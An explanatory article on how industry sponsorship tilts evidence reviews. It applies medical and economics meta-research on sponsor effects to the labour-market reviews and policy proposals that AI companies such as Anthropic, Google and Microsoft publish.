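# How industry funding shapes the evidence reviews that AI companies publish on policy questions

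## How an evidence review is made, and what AI companies publish

An evidence review gathers the existing studies on a question and states what they show together. Doctors rely on reviews to choose treatments and governments rely on them to choose policies, because single studies of the same question often disagree and few people have time to read them all. The people who write reviews therefore have a lot of influence over what everyone else takes the evidence to be. In medicine, a drug's maker sometimes pays for the review of it, and meta-researchers, who study research itself, have spent decades measuring how much difference that makes.

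AI companies now publish reviews too. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one on whether retraining would help workers who lose their jobs to AI. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta publish research and proposals on related questions, such as how many jobs AI will remove and how strictly governments should regulate it. The answers affect these companies' business.

A sponsor is an organisation that pays for a study or review, or employs its authors. A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could influence an author's judgement, whether or not it does. An economist employed by an AI company has a conflict of interest when writing about AI and jobs, even if the work is honest. A sponsor effect is a systematic difference between funded and independent research that favours the sponsor. It can be seen only across many studies, not in a single review.

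A systematic review follows stated rules for finding, choosing and judging studies. In a narrative review, the authors use their own judgement instead. Narrative reviews can be excellent, and may be the only option on a new topic with few studies, but outsiders cannot retrace how the authors chose the studies and reached their conclusions. Either type may include a meta-analysis, a statistical method that combines the results of several studies into one average estimate.

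### From question to publication

A team reviewing whether AI is hurting office workers' job prospects must first settle the exact question, because small changes in wording can change the conclusion. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an analysis of the US labour market, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. He also noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened. A review of AI and unemployment over those months would be reassuring, while a review of AI and entry-level hiring would not.

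The team next sets rules for which studies to include. It can admit only randomised experiments, or also studies that compare exposed and unexposed occupations after the fact. It can set a start date, limit itself to one country, and accept or refuse unpublished working papers and companies' own research. Dates matter more than usual in reviews about AI, since readers may learn little about the agents of 2026 from a study of 2023 chatbots. In a good systematic review, the team fixes these rules before it knows how each one affects the answer.

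The team then chooses databases, search terms and a closing date for its search, and decides whether to ask researchers for unpublished results. Journals tend to prefer studies that found an effect, so a review that searches only journals will usually overstate effects.

Extracting the numbers takes judgment, because a single study may report dozens of figures for different outcomes, time spans and groups of people, and the reviewer has to choose among them. The study's researchers have already made choices too. When X, then called Twitter, tested whether crowd-written fact-checks slow the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured engagement only after a note had appeared, by which time most of the sharing had happened. A measure of total sharing would have led to a very different conclusion, according to Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence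 in Tech Research*. A reviewer who uses the published figure also adopts the researchers' choice of what to measure.

In the simplest meta-analysis, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the studies' estimates. Each study's weight is 1/s², where s is its standard error (a measure of how imprecise its estimate is). This "fixed-effect" method assumes that every study estimates the same true effect. The "random-effects" method assumes that the true effect varies from place to place, and uses weights of 1/(s² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects. The extra term makes the weights more equal, so small studies count for more than under the fixed-effect method.

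In an invented example, a large study of a training programme finds a gain of $500 a year with a standard error of $100, and a small one finds $2,000 with a standard error of $400. The fixed-effect average is about $590. A common formula for τ gives about $1,020, which makes the random-effects average $1,200. Both methods are respectable, but with the same data the second gives an average about twice as large. The team must also decide whether to average such different results at all.

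After reporting their results, reviewers decide what the numbers mean, including how strong a result must be to count as real. Researchers usually judge this by a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least this large if there were no true effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared how Meta's researchers treated evidence of Facebook's benefits and harms. In work on benefits to well-being, the researchers accepted p-values below 0.1. In studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, run with outside collaborators, they applied a stricter correction because they were testing many outcomes at once. One of those studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The raw p-value was 0.015, but the corrected value was 0.076, so the researchers reported the finding as not significant. The correction itself is good practice, but using a looser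 standard for benefits is a problem.

Recommendations go further still, because they depend on costs and values that the studies do not contain. If training raises earnings by $1,200 a year, two authors can both read the evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to expand the training or send people the money directly.

The last choice is whether, when and through whom to publish. A journal sends a manuscript to outside referees, but a company can post a review on its own website the day its staff finish it, or never release it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies' researchers generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They cite a Facebook paper on a measure that appeared to cut hate speech. They know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, and they suspect but cannot show that the company had tried other measures.

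### Four kinds of company publication

Evidence reviews in the strict sense are only a small part of what AI companies publish on policy. The companies' policy proposals, the outside research they pay for and the analyses of their own usage data reach the same legislators and journalists, and readers need to check different things in each.

A reader can in principle look up every source in a review of other people's studies. *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025* (Butler, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the fifth in a yearly series, summarises recent research on AI and work. All eleven editors work at Microsoft. They mark Microsoft's own studies and state that the views belong to the researchers and not to the company. Their introduction gives no search terms or inclusion rules, so this is a narrative review. One of the marked Microsoft studies, which supports claims about why workers resist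 AI tools that managers impose on them, lists "Internal" in place of a publisher, so an outsider presumably cannot read it.

A critique of a single influential study is similar to an evidence review. In January 2026, two Google economists, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), published *Looking for the Ladder*, a response to a Stanford paper that had found weak employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, published the response and listed their positions at Google. The paper was reassuring but cautious: "Reassurance in the present should not preclude vigilance in the future."

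Analyses of usage data are harder to check, because the company holds the records. In July 2026, *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) introduced ATLAS, a Google study of 15 million interactions with the company's AI products. Iscenko and Strand reported that people use AI for about 21% of the tasks in a typical job, and that fewer than 10% of work interactions fully automate a task. The data come from the Gemini app, the AI Mode in Google's search engine, and the interface through which developers call Gemini. Iscenko and Strand note that the data leave out products including Google's enterprise platforms and its agentic coding tools, in which software agents carry out programming work. One would expect more automation in those products, so the figure of under 10% may not hold for Google's AI business as a whole.

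Microsoft and Anthropic also publish research based on data from their own products. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) uses such data, adjusted for market share, to estimate that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of the year. It also uses public employment figures to suggest that AI may be raising demand for software developers, whose numbers in the United States grew 8.5% in 2025. The same figures could be used to argue that growth is slowing, since developer employment in March 2026 was about 4% higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks uses of Claude across occupations, and the company has analysed 207,000 research sessions to see how scientists use the model.

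Policy proposals cite plenty of evidence, but with no promise to cover it evenly. The fullest example is the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which matches remedies to three levels of US unemployment. At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic proposes investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance (a temporary top-up for people who take a lower-paid job after losing a better one), training grants, and tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles when they adopt AI. At about 10%, the main remedy is longer unemployment insurance, and Anthropic would also support regulation to slow how fast firms displace workers, provided it binds the whole field. For unemployment above historical peaks, the company says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies, but it lists candidates such as a universal basic income and levies on AI use.

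Anthropic backs most of the remedies with a sentence or two of evidence, based on what it calls "our reading of the existing evidence". It is candid in places, citing a favourable American study of wage insurance and then less encouraging ones from Canada and Germany, and calling the record of traditional government retraining mixed. But the framework doesn't explain how the company found or selected its citations, so each entry is in effect a very short narrative review.

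Parts of the framework serve Anthropic's interests and other parts go against them. Anthropic wants the investment accounts to be able to hold equity in AI companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's announcement accompanying the framework, notes that existing accounts can hold only index funds. This change would share the gains and also give millions of voters a stake in the value of AI firms. A levy on computing power or on tokens, the units of text that models process, would fall directly on Anthropic.

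OpenAI's April paper called for a public wealth fund, fast-response safety nets and quicker construction of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Quicker grid construction would help OpenAI directly, because data centres need the grid. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "a starting point for discussion". Google had endorsed two dozen bills in the US Congress by June 2026. Wall's *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition* sorts them into measuring AI's economic effects, teaching AI skills and encouraging AI adoption.

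AI companies also pay for outside research, which is published under another organisation's name. In May 2025 the research arm of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, released a study of open-source AI that Meta had commissioned. Meta gives away its Llama models, so it has a stake in the subject. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) publicised the findings that 89% of organisations that use AI use some open-source AI, and that two-thirds of those surveyed think it cheaper to deploy than proprietary models. The cost finding reflects respondents' beliefs rather than measured costs. ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper* reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source body OpenUK, objected that the Llama models do not qualify as open source and that neither Meta nor the study acknowledged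 this. A second joint report from the Linux Foundation and Meta, published in February 2026, put the share of Indian startups that use open-source AI at 76% (Linux Foundation, 2026).

Google commissions research of this sort in Britain. For *Google's Economic Impact in the UK* (2026), the consultancy Public First polled 5,578 adults and found that advanced AI users were 84% more likely than others to report a promotion in the past year, after controlling for age, education, sector and similar factors. A note under one chart describes the promotion and salary figures as associations, not causal effects. Google's UK managing director nevertheless makes a causal claim in the foreword, calling AI use one of the few levers that can "genuinely raise the floor for all". The report also recommends that the government take a "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", though the poll provides little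 evidence about regulation.

Grants give researchers more freedom than commissions because the recipients propose the projects. In April 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026) announced $15 million from Google's philanthropic arm for think tanks and universities, bringing the programme's total to more than $35 million. In August, OpenAI chose 14 projects from more than 400 applicants, with $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its own models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). OpenAI says it wants the recipients to challenge its April proposals as well as build on them. Companies also offer data and collaboration, as in the Economic Research Exchange that OpenAI (2026) opened to outside economists in June.

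### Which answer would the sponsor like?

In a drug trial, the sponsor's preferred result is known before the trial begins, because the manufacturer wants its drug to beat the alternative. Meta-researchers can therefore sort trials by funder, count how often the results in each group favour the drug, and call the difference a sponsor effect. The Meta and Public First reports come close to this pattern, because each concerns the benefits of something the sponsor offers. Research on AI and jobs fits the pattern much less well.

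An AI company may benefit from reassuring findings about AI's effect on work. Google's finding that little work is fully automated suggests that AI mostly assists workers, and if so, there is less reason to tax it or slow it down.

An AI company may also gain from alarm. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. CNN (2025) noted in a commentary that the warning came days after a major model release and drew attention to Anthropic's work. In *The billion-dollar justification*, Stout (2026) argued that AI giants need people to fear for their jobs because the fear helps to justify the investment. Stout runs another AI company, webAI, and so has a stake too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that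 suited it, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. None of these critics offers evidence of motive, but they do show that a frightening forecast has plausible commercial uses for an AI company, whereas a frightening trial result would have none for a drug's maker.

A company may also care more about the remedy than about the size of the problem. In April 2026 Google gathered officials, businesses and civil society groups in Washington to discuss AI and work, and announced new training programmes. Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026) described this as an attempt to define Washington's approach before policymakers did. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, wanted stronger collective bargaining instead. Google's chief economist told Axios that AI "is not something that is happening to us", and Microsoft's chief scientist opened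 the 2025 review with almost the same line about the future of work. Both add that society shapes the outcome. That is true but incomplete, and it turns attention to training and adoption and away from developers' decisions.

Even for a single firm, it can be hard to say which answer the sponsor would prefer. At Anthropic, Amodei softened his forecasts in May 2026, then hardened them again in June and called for wage insurance and universal basic income. In July McCrory wrote that AI was unlikely to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. Lichtenberg described the company as straddling two positions. Suppose Anthropic then publishes a review of some remedy for job loss. A finding that the remedy works would calm legislators, while a finding that it falls short would support the chief executive's warnings and the case for the larger programmes in the company's own framework. A critic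 who decides what the company's interest is only after seeing the result could call either finding self-serving. So anyone testing for a sponsor effect in this field has to write down beforehand which answer the sponsor would prefer, and on many questions about jobs informed people would disagree about that.

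## How far funding shifts the results and conclusions of medical reviews

Meta-researchers looking for a sponsor effect in medicine usually make two counts of favourable publications, one based on results (the numbers a publication reports) and one based on conclusions (what its authors say the numbers mean). Researchers often express the comparison between sponsored and independent work as a risk ratio, which is how many times as often something happens in one group as in another. A risk ratio of 1 means no difference.

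### Single studies

The broadest evidence concerns single studies of drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had other funding. It is a review from Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research and does not let companies sponsor them. Sponsored studies had favourable results 1.27 times as often, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 in 100 independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76 in 100 sponsored ones did.

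Lundh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the flaws that reviewers routinely check for. Sponsored and other studies did not differ on whether they assigned patients at random, hid the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, kept track of dropouts, and reported all the outcomes they should have. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who applied the standard checklist would pass the sponsored studies and still end up with evidence that favours the manufacturer. Either the cause is something the checklist misses, such as the choice of rival drug to test against, or companies tend to back products that work.

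Sponsored studies also had conclusions that matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

The searches behind these figures ended in 2015, but recent trials look similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 prominent trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded entirely and 80% of those it funded in part. The comparison does not include independent trials.

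Anyone who reviews sponsored studies inherits this lean, however independent the reviewer. A reviewer's own conflict of interest could then add to it.

### Reviews of studies

Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* (Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, 2019) covers ten studies that compared systematic reviews with and without financial conflicts of interest, 1,010 reviews in all. The conflicts involved drug or device companies and ranged from full company funding to an author's consulting fees. Across seven studies of 411 reviews, those with a conflict reached conclusions favouring the product 1.98 times as often as those without. The confidence interval runs from 1.26 to 3.11, so the true ratio could be a modest increase or a tripling. Hansen and colleagues detected no difference in the reviews' numerical results.

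Reviewers with conflicts of interest may calculate their results honestly and then overstate them in their conclusions, but there is little evidence that the results are unaffected. That evidence consists of one study that compared the size of treatment effects in 14 reviews and another that compared how often 124 reviews had favourable results. In an interview for Cochrane's *Featured Review*, Hansen said there was not enough data to determine whether conflicts affect results. Hansen's evidence already includes both studies, so their figures do not add to the 1.98, but they show what the comparisons involved.

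*Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses* (Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche, 2006) searched 1,596 Cochrane reviews for any that compared two drugs and had a counterpart in a medical journal on the same drugs and disease, with the two published within two years of each other. It found 24 pairs. In eight of them, the journal review had industry support, such as a grant, a company author or help with the statistics. One of those eight reached no conclusion about using the drug. The other seven recommended it without reservations, but none of the matching Cochrane reviews did.

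Jørgensen and colleagues could compare treatment effects in seven pairs of reviews. On average the effects were similar, with a pooled difference of less than half a standard error (P = 0.64). But the differences varied between pairs by much more than chance would produce (P = 0.004), partly because the two reviews in a pair often included different trials. These real disagreements cancelled out in the average. A sample of seven pairs could also easily miss a moderate lean towards the sponsor.

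The other study, *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007), examined 124 meta-analyses of blood pressure drugs. Of these, 49 had financial ties to a single drug company. The remaining 75 had money from non-profit bodies, several companies, or undisclosed sources. Yank and colleagues counted a result as favourable if it was statistically significant in the drug's favour, and judged separately whether the conclusion favoured the drug.

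In the single-company group, 27 of 49 reviews (55%) had favourable results but 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions. The published ratios imply that in the other group 49 of 75 (65%) had favourable results and 55 (73%) had favourable conclusions. Favourable conclusions were more common than favourable results in both groups, by 37 percentage points in the single-company group and 8 in the other.

Yank and colleagues found that 92% of reviews with financial ties to one drug company (45 of 49) reached favorable conclusions, compared with 73% of other reviews (55 of 75). They report this difference as an odds ratio of 4.09, or 5.11 after adjusting for the quality of the reviews. Odds ratios can look dramatic when the outcome is common in both groups, and the unadjusted risk ratio here is only 1.25.

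Judging whether a conclusion is "favourable" is also subjective. One researcher coded all 124 reviews, knowing which had company ties. A second, who did not know, coded 24 of them. Their agreement on conclusions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A critic checked a few of the papers in *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), a letter to the *BMJ*, which had published the study. One paper that Yank had coded as favouring the drug losartan described losartan and three rivals as comparable. The critic's company writes manuscripts for drug companies, but the example looks like a real error.

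Five such errors among the 45 would cut the rate of favourable conclusions from 92% to 82%, and the difference between the two groups would no longer be statistically significant. The gap between results and conclusions within the single-company group would still be 27 points. Epstein (2007), in *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, acknowledged that the coding was subjective but still thought the main findings robust. That seems fair for the gap but a little too strong for the odds ratio.

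### How a conclusion departs from its numbers

In one of Jørgensen's pairs, the two reviews used exactly the same evidence, two trials that compared the newer blood thinner enoxaparin with standard heparin in 7,081 patients with acute heart problems. Both reviews found that enoxaparin worked better and that heparin caused fewer minor bleeds. The Cochrane review added that heparin was cheaper and that longer trials were needed. The industry-supported review cited an economic study to argue that enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care.

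Sometimes the conflicted authors leave out a caveat. In the pair of reviews on celecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, the Cochrane authors warned that its advantage over older painkillers in avoiding stomach ulcers might fade within a year, which matters to patients who take it for longer. The industry-supported authors gave no such warning.

Industry-supported authors can also explain a problem away. Two reviews of the antipsychotic amisulpride both found a pattern suggesting that unfavourable trials had gone unpublished. The Cochrane authors told readers to treat the result with care. The industry-supported authors dismissed the pattern, citing the manufacturer's statement that no other studies existed.

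Selective emphasis can also shift a review's conclusions. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a review with undeclared funding that analysed the outcome in eight ways and highlighted the largest difference. Reviews can easily leave out costs, too. Seven of the eight Cochrane reviews cited the new drug's higher price as a problem, but none of the industry-supported ones did.

A review's conclusions can go beyond its results without any false statement, which helps to explain why journals publish such reviews. Yank and colleagues point out that editors and referees must have read the ones they studied. AI companies often publish without referees, and their reports can have the same gap, as Public First's report for Google did between its charts and its foreword.

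Two honest teams can also reach opposite conclusions from the same trials. In another of Jørgensen's pairs, on preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, neither review had industry support. The two teams included the same trials but weighed benefits against harms differently and recommended different drugs. A single disputed conclusion is therefore weak evidence of industry influence. The case against sponsors rests on the direction of the disagreements across many reviews.

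### Sweetened drinks and rival sponsors

Most AI company publications look more like the food research examined in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) than like a Cochrane review. The paper covers 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Only four included a meta-analysis, and only six had a comprehensive search.

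Among reviews by authors with a financial conflict involving the food industry, 18 of 22 had conclusions favourable to the drinks, compared with 1 of 9 among the remaining reviews, a risk ratio of 7.36. The abstract reports this ratio but mistakenly gives the second figure as 4 of 9, which would make the ratio about 1.8. The paper's table lists one favourable and eight unfavourable reviews in that group, and its total of 19 favourable reviews matches those counts.

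The correct ratio is still very imprecise, with an interval of 1.15 to 47.22, because it depends on a single favourable review among the nine without conflicts of interest. If two of the nine had been favourable, the ratio would have halved.

Mandrioli and colleagues also counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as a favourable conclusion, because it is consistent with the drinks having no link to weight gain. This is defensible, since doubt benefits a company whose product is under suspicion, but it puts "safe" and "unknown" in the same category. The choice would matter just as much in a study of AI companies, since a firm facing regulation may be content with a finding that the evidence of harm is unclear.

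In this sample the results differed as well as the conclusions. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, against 1 of 23 without industry sponsors. These numbers are tiny, and Mandrioli and colleagues found the results of 12 reviews too confusing to classify, but the difference is a reason to doubt that sponsors affect only the wording of conclusions. Research on the painkiller rofecoxib gives another reason. In 2001 a meta-analysis supported by its maker, Merck, found no increased risk of blood clots in the arteries. A later independent meta-analysis found an increased risk and, according to Jørgensen and colleagues, the first team already had access to the evidence for it. The drug left the market in 2004 because of clots.

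In the sweetener study, all four reviews funded by competitors (the sugar and water industries) had unfavourable conclusions. The other 18 reviews by authors with conflicts of interest all favoured the drinks. A tendency for industry to fund good products would not easily explain this difference, because competing industries funded reviews of the same drinks. Mandrioli and colleagues cite a similar finding from trials that compare one statin (a cholesterol drug) with another, where results tend to favour the company that paid. They also cite earlier work on reviews of sugary drinks.

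Bero, a coauthor of the sweetener study, later led a broader analysis of nutrition research and was more cautious. The team thought the evidence suggested, but could not establish, that sponsorship affected studies' conclusions, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *Review of industry-sponsored nutrition studies ‘suggests’ they’re more likely to have favourable conclusions* (2016).

### Do companies just back better products?

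Hansen and colleagues rated eight of their ten studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of confounding, meaning that some other difference between the groups might explain the result. For example, if companies mostly pay for reviews of drugs that work well, their reviews will justifiably be more favourable.

Comparing matched reviews largely addresses the possibility that industry-funded reviews are more favorable because they cover better drugs. Jørgensen paired reviews of the same drugs for the same disease from about the same time, so if a drug deserves praise, both teams should praise it. Hansen and colleagues found two studies with matched designs, and the results of both agreed with the overall finding on conclusions.

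Yank and colleagues raised a better objection to the pairs. Cochrane authors follow a common method that encourages caution, so the pairs may compare Cochrane with everyone else instead of independent authors with conflicted ones. Jørgensen's remaining 16 pairs, in which the journal review had non-profit, undeclared or no support, help test this. Three of the journal reviews recommended the drug without reservations, as did three of the Cochrane reviews. Journal authors without declared industry support were therefore about as cautious as Cochrane's, and only the industry-supported ones were less so. But the numbers are small, and Jørgensen's team worked at a Cochrane centre and knew which reviews were Cochrane's.

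A follow-up study without matching had a less clear result. In *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues, 2008), 4 of 10 industry-supported reviews recommended the drug without reservations, compared with 4 of 18 with non-profit or no support. The ratio of 1.8 is close to Hansen's, but with so few reviews the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.57). The study falls within the period Hansen searched and is probably among the seven she pooled.

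Quality scores differed more clearly, with a median of 2.5 out of 7 for industry-supported reviews and 6 for the others. When the team removed all the Cochrane reviews, the medians fell to 2 and 3, so much of the gap was between Cochrane reviews and the rest.

Matched designs cannot show whether money changed a reviewer's mind or whether companies hired reviewers who already liked the drug. Either way, readers get a conclusion that leans toward the drug.

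### Null findings and later studies

Studies published since Hansen's search ended in 2016 are small and mixed. Rulon, Powers and colleagues (2021), in *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses*, compared 23 reviews of treatments for melanoma, a skin cancer. Conclusions favoured the treatment in 9 of 12 reviews with a conflicted author and 5 of 11 without. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), and Rulon and colleagues concluded that conflicts did not appear to influence outcomes. The sample is too small to support that conclusion, because it cannot distinguish the observed ratio of about 1.65 from either 1 (no difference) or 2. None of the reviews had industry funding, so the comparison covers only authors' personal ties.

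*Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate* (Snellman, Carlberg and Olsson, 2023) assessed 44 reviews of a common drug for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. Six of the 22 reviews whose authors had conflicts of interest had a low risk of bias, compared with one of the 21 whose authors had none. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what Hansen found. The paper did not compare the reviews' conclusions, and a well-conducted review can still have a slanted conclusion. In Yank's data, better quality was associated with more favourable results but not with conclusions.

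*Scoping Review of Published Oncology Meta-analyses in High-Impact Oncology Journals* found favourable conclusions in 17 of 21 meta-analyses whose authors had industry funding, and in 7 of 9 that industry funded directly. Agreement between the people judging the conclusions was moderate (kappa 0.59), as it was in Yank's study.

Hidden conflicts make all these comparisons harder. Rulon and colleagues found conflicts for 25 of 120 authors, 20 of whom had declared none. Snellman and colleagues found undeclared conflicts in 8 of 44 reviews, and Mandrioli and colleagues in 13 of 31. When researchers rely on declarations alone, some conflicted reviews end up in the "independent" group, which usually makes a sponsor effect look smaller than it is. This is less of a problem for reviews that AI companies write themselves, because company employees are easy to identify, but it could matter a lot for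 work by outside academics who have received grants or free computing from those companies.

The field is also small. Bero coauthored the studies by Lundh, Yank and Mandrioli, and Lundh worked with Hansen. People who have spent years documenting industry bias have an intellectual stake in finding it. The less conclusive work by Rulon's and Snellman's teams is valuable partly because it comes from outside this group.

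### Profession matters too

Hansen and colleagues left out interests such as that of a surgeon who reviews an operation he or she performs for a fee. Breast cancer screening shows how much this might matter. In *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* (2017), Raichand, Dunn and colleagues graded 59 conclusions as favourable to routine screening or not. The conclusions came from 50 systematic reviews, some of which drew separate conclusions for different age groups.

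Clinicians reached favourable conclusions in 12 of 19 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for other authors, who mostly worked in public health, epidemiology or statistics. That is a ratio of 1.9, about the same as Hansen's figure for financial conflicts. Conclusions were also favourable more often when authors declared a financial interest (6 of 8) than when they declared none (10 of 32). The type of studies included, the outcomes chosen and the use of meta-analysis were not clearly associated with the conclusion.

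Clinicians may give more weight than statisticians to cancers caught early, or may know things about screening that statisticians miss. Either way, reviewers' training can tilt a review even when no company is involved. Reviewers at an AI company share an employer and often a professional outlook, and a reader cannot tell from a review's conclusion which of the two influenced it.

### Guidelines, opinion pieces and narrative reviews

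*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of four types of document other than systematic reviews: guidelines for doctors, reports by committees that advise regulators, opinion pieces and narrative reviews. Across all four types, documents with financial conflicts recommended the drug or device 1.26 times as often as those without (confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). The team added this combined analysis after the fact. In the planned analyses, which treated each type separately, every confidence interval included 1 (no difference).

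| Type of publication | What favoured the product | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single drug and device studies | Results | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 papers, Lundh and colleagues |
| Single drug and device studies | Conclusions | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 papers, Lundh and colleagues |
| Systematic reviews | Results | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) | 124 reviews, Hansen and colleagues |
| Systematic reviews | Conclusions | 1.98 (1.26–3.11) | 411 reviews, Hansen and colleagues |
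| Clinical guidelines | Recommendations | 1.26 (0.93–1.69) | 86 guidelines, Nejstgaard and colleagues |
| Advisory committee reports | Recommendations | 1.20 (0.99–1.45) | 629 reports, Nejstgaard and colleagues |
| Opinion pieces | Recommendations | 2.62 (0.91–7.55) | 284 pieces, Nejstgaard and colleagues |
| Narrative reviews | Recommendations | 1.20 (0.97–1.49) | 457 reviews, Nejstgaard and colleagues |

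Nejstgaard and colleagues found 21 studies, 15 of which were at risk of confounding, often because they compared documents about different drugs. The four estimates all point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* calls the real extent of the influence uncertain, citing the interval for guidelines as a reason.

Nejstgaard and colleagues calculated a "number needed to read" of about eight for narrative reviews. Someone who read eight conflicted reviews instead of eight unconflicted ones would expect to find one extra favourable recommendation.

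### What carries over to AI companies

Most AI company reviews are narrative, so the closest medical estimate is the 1.20 for narrative reviews rather than the better-known 1.98. The 1.20 may well be too low, because a conflict in the medical studies could be as slight as a consulting fee, whereas AI company reviews are usually written by employees whose employer also decides whether to publish.

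A larger difficulty is that all these ratios depend on knowing which answer the sponsor prefers. They are a reasonable guide to a review of how much Google's or Anthropic's products help their users, but little help with a review of retraining, where that preference is unclear.

When a funder's preference is clear, the medical figures suggest giving more weight to conclusions that go against it. Of Yank's 49 single-company reviews, 45 favoured the drug, so a doctor learned very little from one more favourable conclusion and would have learned much more from an unfavourable one. An AI company's review likewise deserves more weight when it concludes against the company's evident interest, provided the reader identified that interest before seeing the conclusion.

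Doctors can also protect themselves by ignoring a review's conclusion and reading its pooled estimate. There is only limited evidence that sponsors don't influence the estimate, but doctors can at least compare it with the prose. Most narrative reviews have no pooled estimate, so the authors' overall judgement is the only summary of the evidence. To check it, a reader has to go back to the cited studies and search for relevant ones that the review left out.

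## Whether the effect appears in economics, education and technology research

AI companies write mostly about jobs, schools and the effects of technology on its users. Researchers in these fields have measured sponsor effects far less often than medical researchers have. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues knew of only two economics papers that had done so by comparing existing studies when they wrote *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). One found that government-financed studies put the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which the economy grows for each extra dollar the government spends, 33% higher on average than unfunded studies did. The other compared central bankers with academics.

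### Central banks judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought bonds on a huge scale to revive their economies, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). They also employ many of the economists who study whether it worked. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) gathered 54 studies of QE in the United States, Britain and the euro area. About 60% of the studies' authors worked mainly for a central bank. To compare programmes of different sizes, the team converted each estimate to the effect of buying bonds worth 1% of GDP.

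The average study found that buying this amount raised output by 0.24% at the peak. After adjusting for the country and for the number and experience of the authors, papers written entirely by central bankers found an effect on output 0.15 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics. For prices the gap was 0.20 points, slightly more than the average effect on prices. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, compared with half of the academic papers.

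Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts, even when they reported effects on output of the same size. This resembles the gap between results and conclusions in medical reviews, but the evidence for it is weaker. The difference appeared with a word list that Fabo and colleagues made for economics papers, and not with two standard dictionaries. They say the standard dictionaries suit economics poorly because one of them counts "argue" as a negative word.

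Weale and Wieladek (2023) seriously challenge the numerical gap between central bank and academic papers in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*. Ordinary regression squares each error, so a few extreme estimates can dominate the result. They reran the analysis with median regression, which gives extreme values less influence, and with a method designed to resist all kinds of outliers. The table shows the gap in percentage points, with all the adjustments included.

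| Estimated effect of QE | Ordinary regression | Median regression | Outlier-resistant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, at the peak | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.000 |
| Output, by the end of the period | 0.122 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Prices, at the peak | 0.200 | 0.069 | 0.044 |
| Prices, by the end of the period | 0.189 | 0.075 | 0.064 |

None of the gaps in the last two columns is statistically significant. In all twelve versions that Weale and Wieladek ran, the median-regression gap stayed positive but shrank to between about a fifth and just over half of its original size. So the typical central bank paper may be slightly more optimistic than the typical academic one, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

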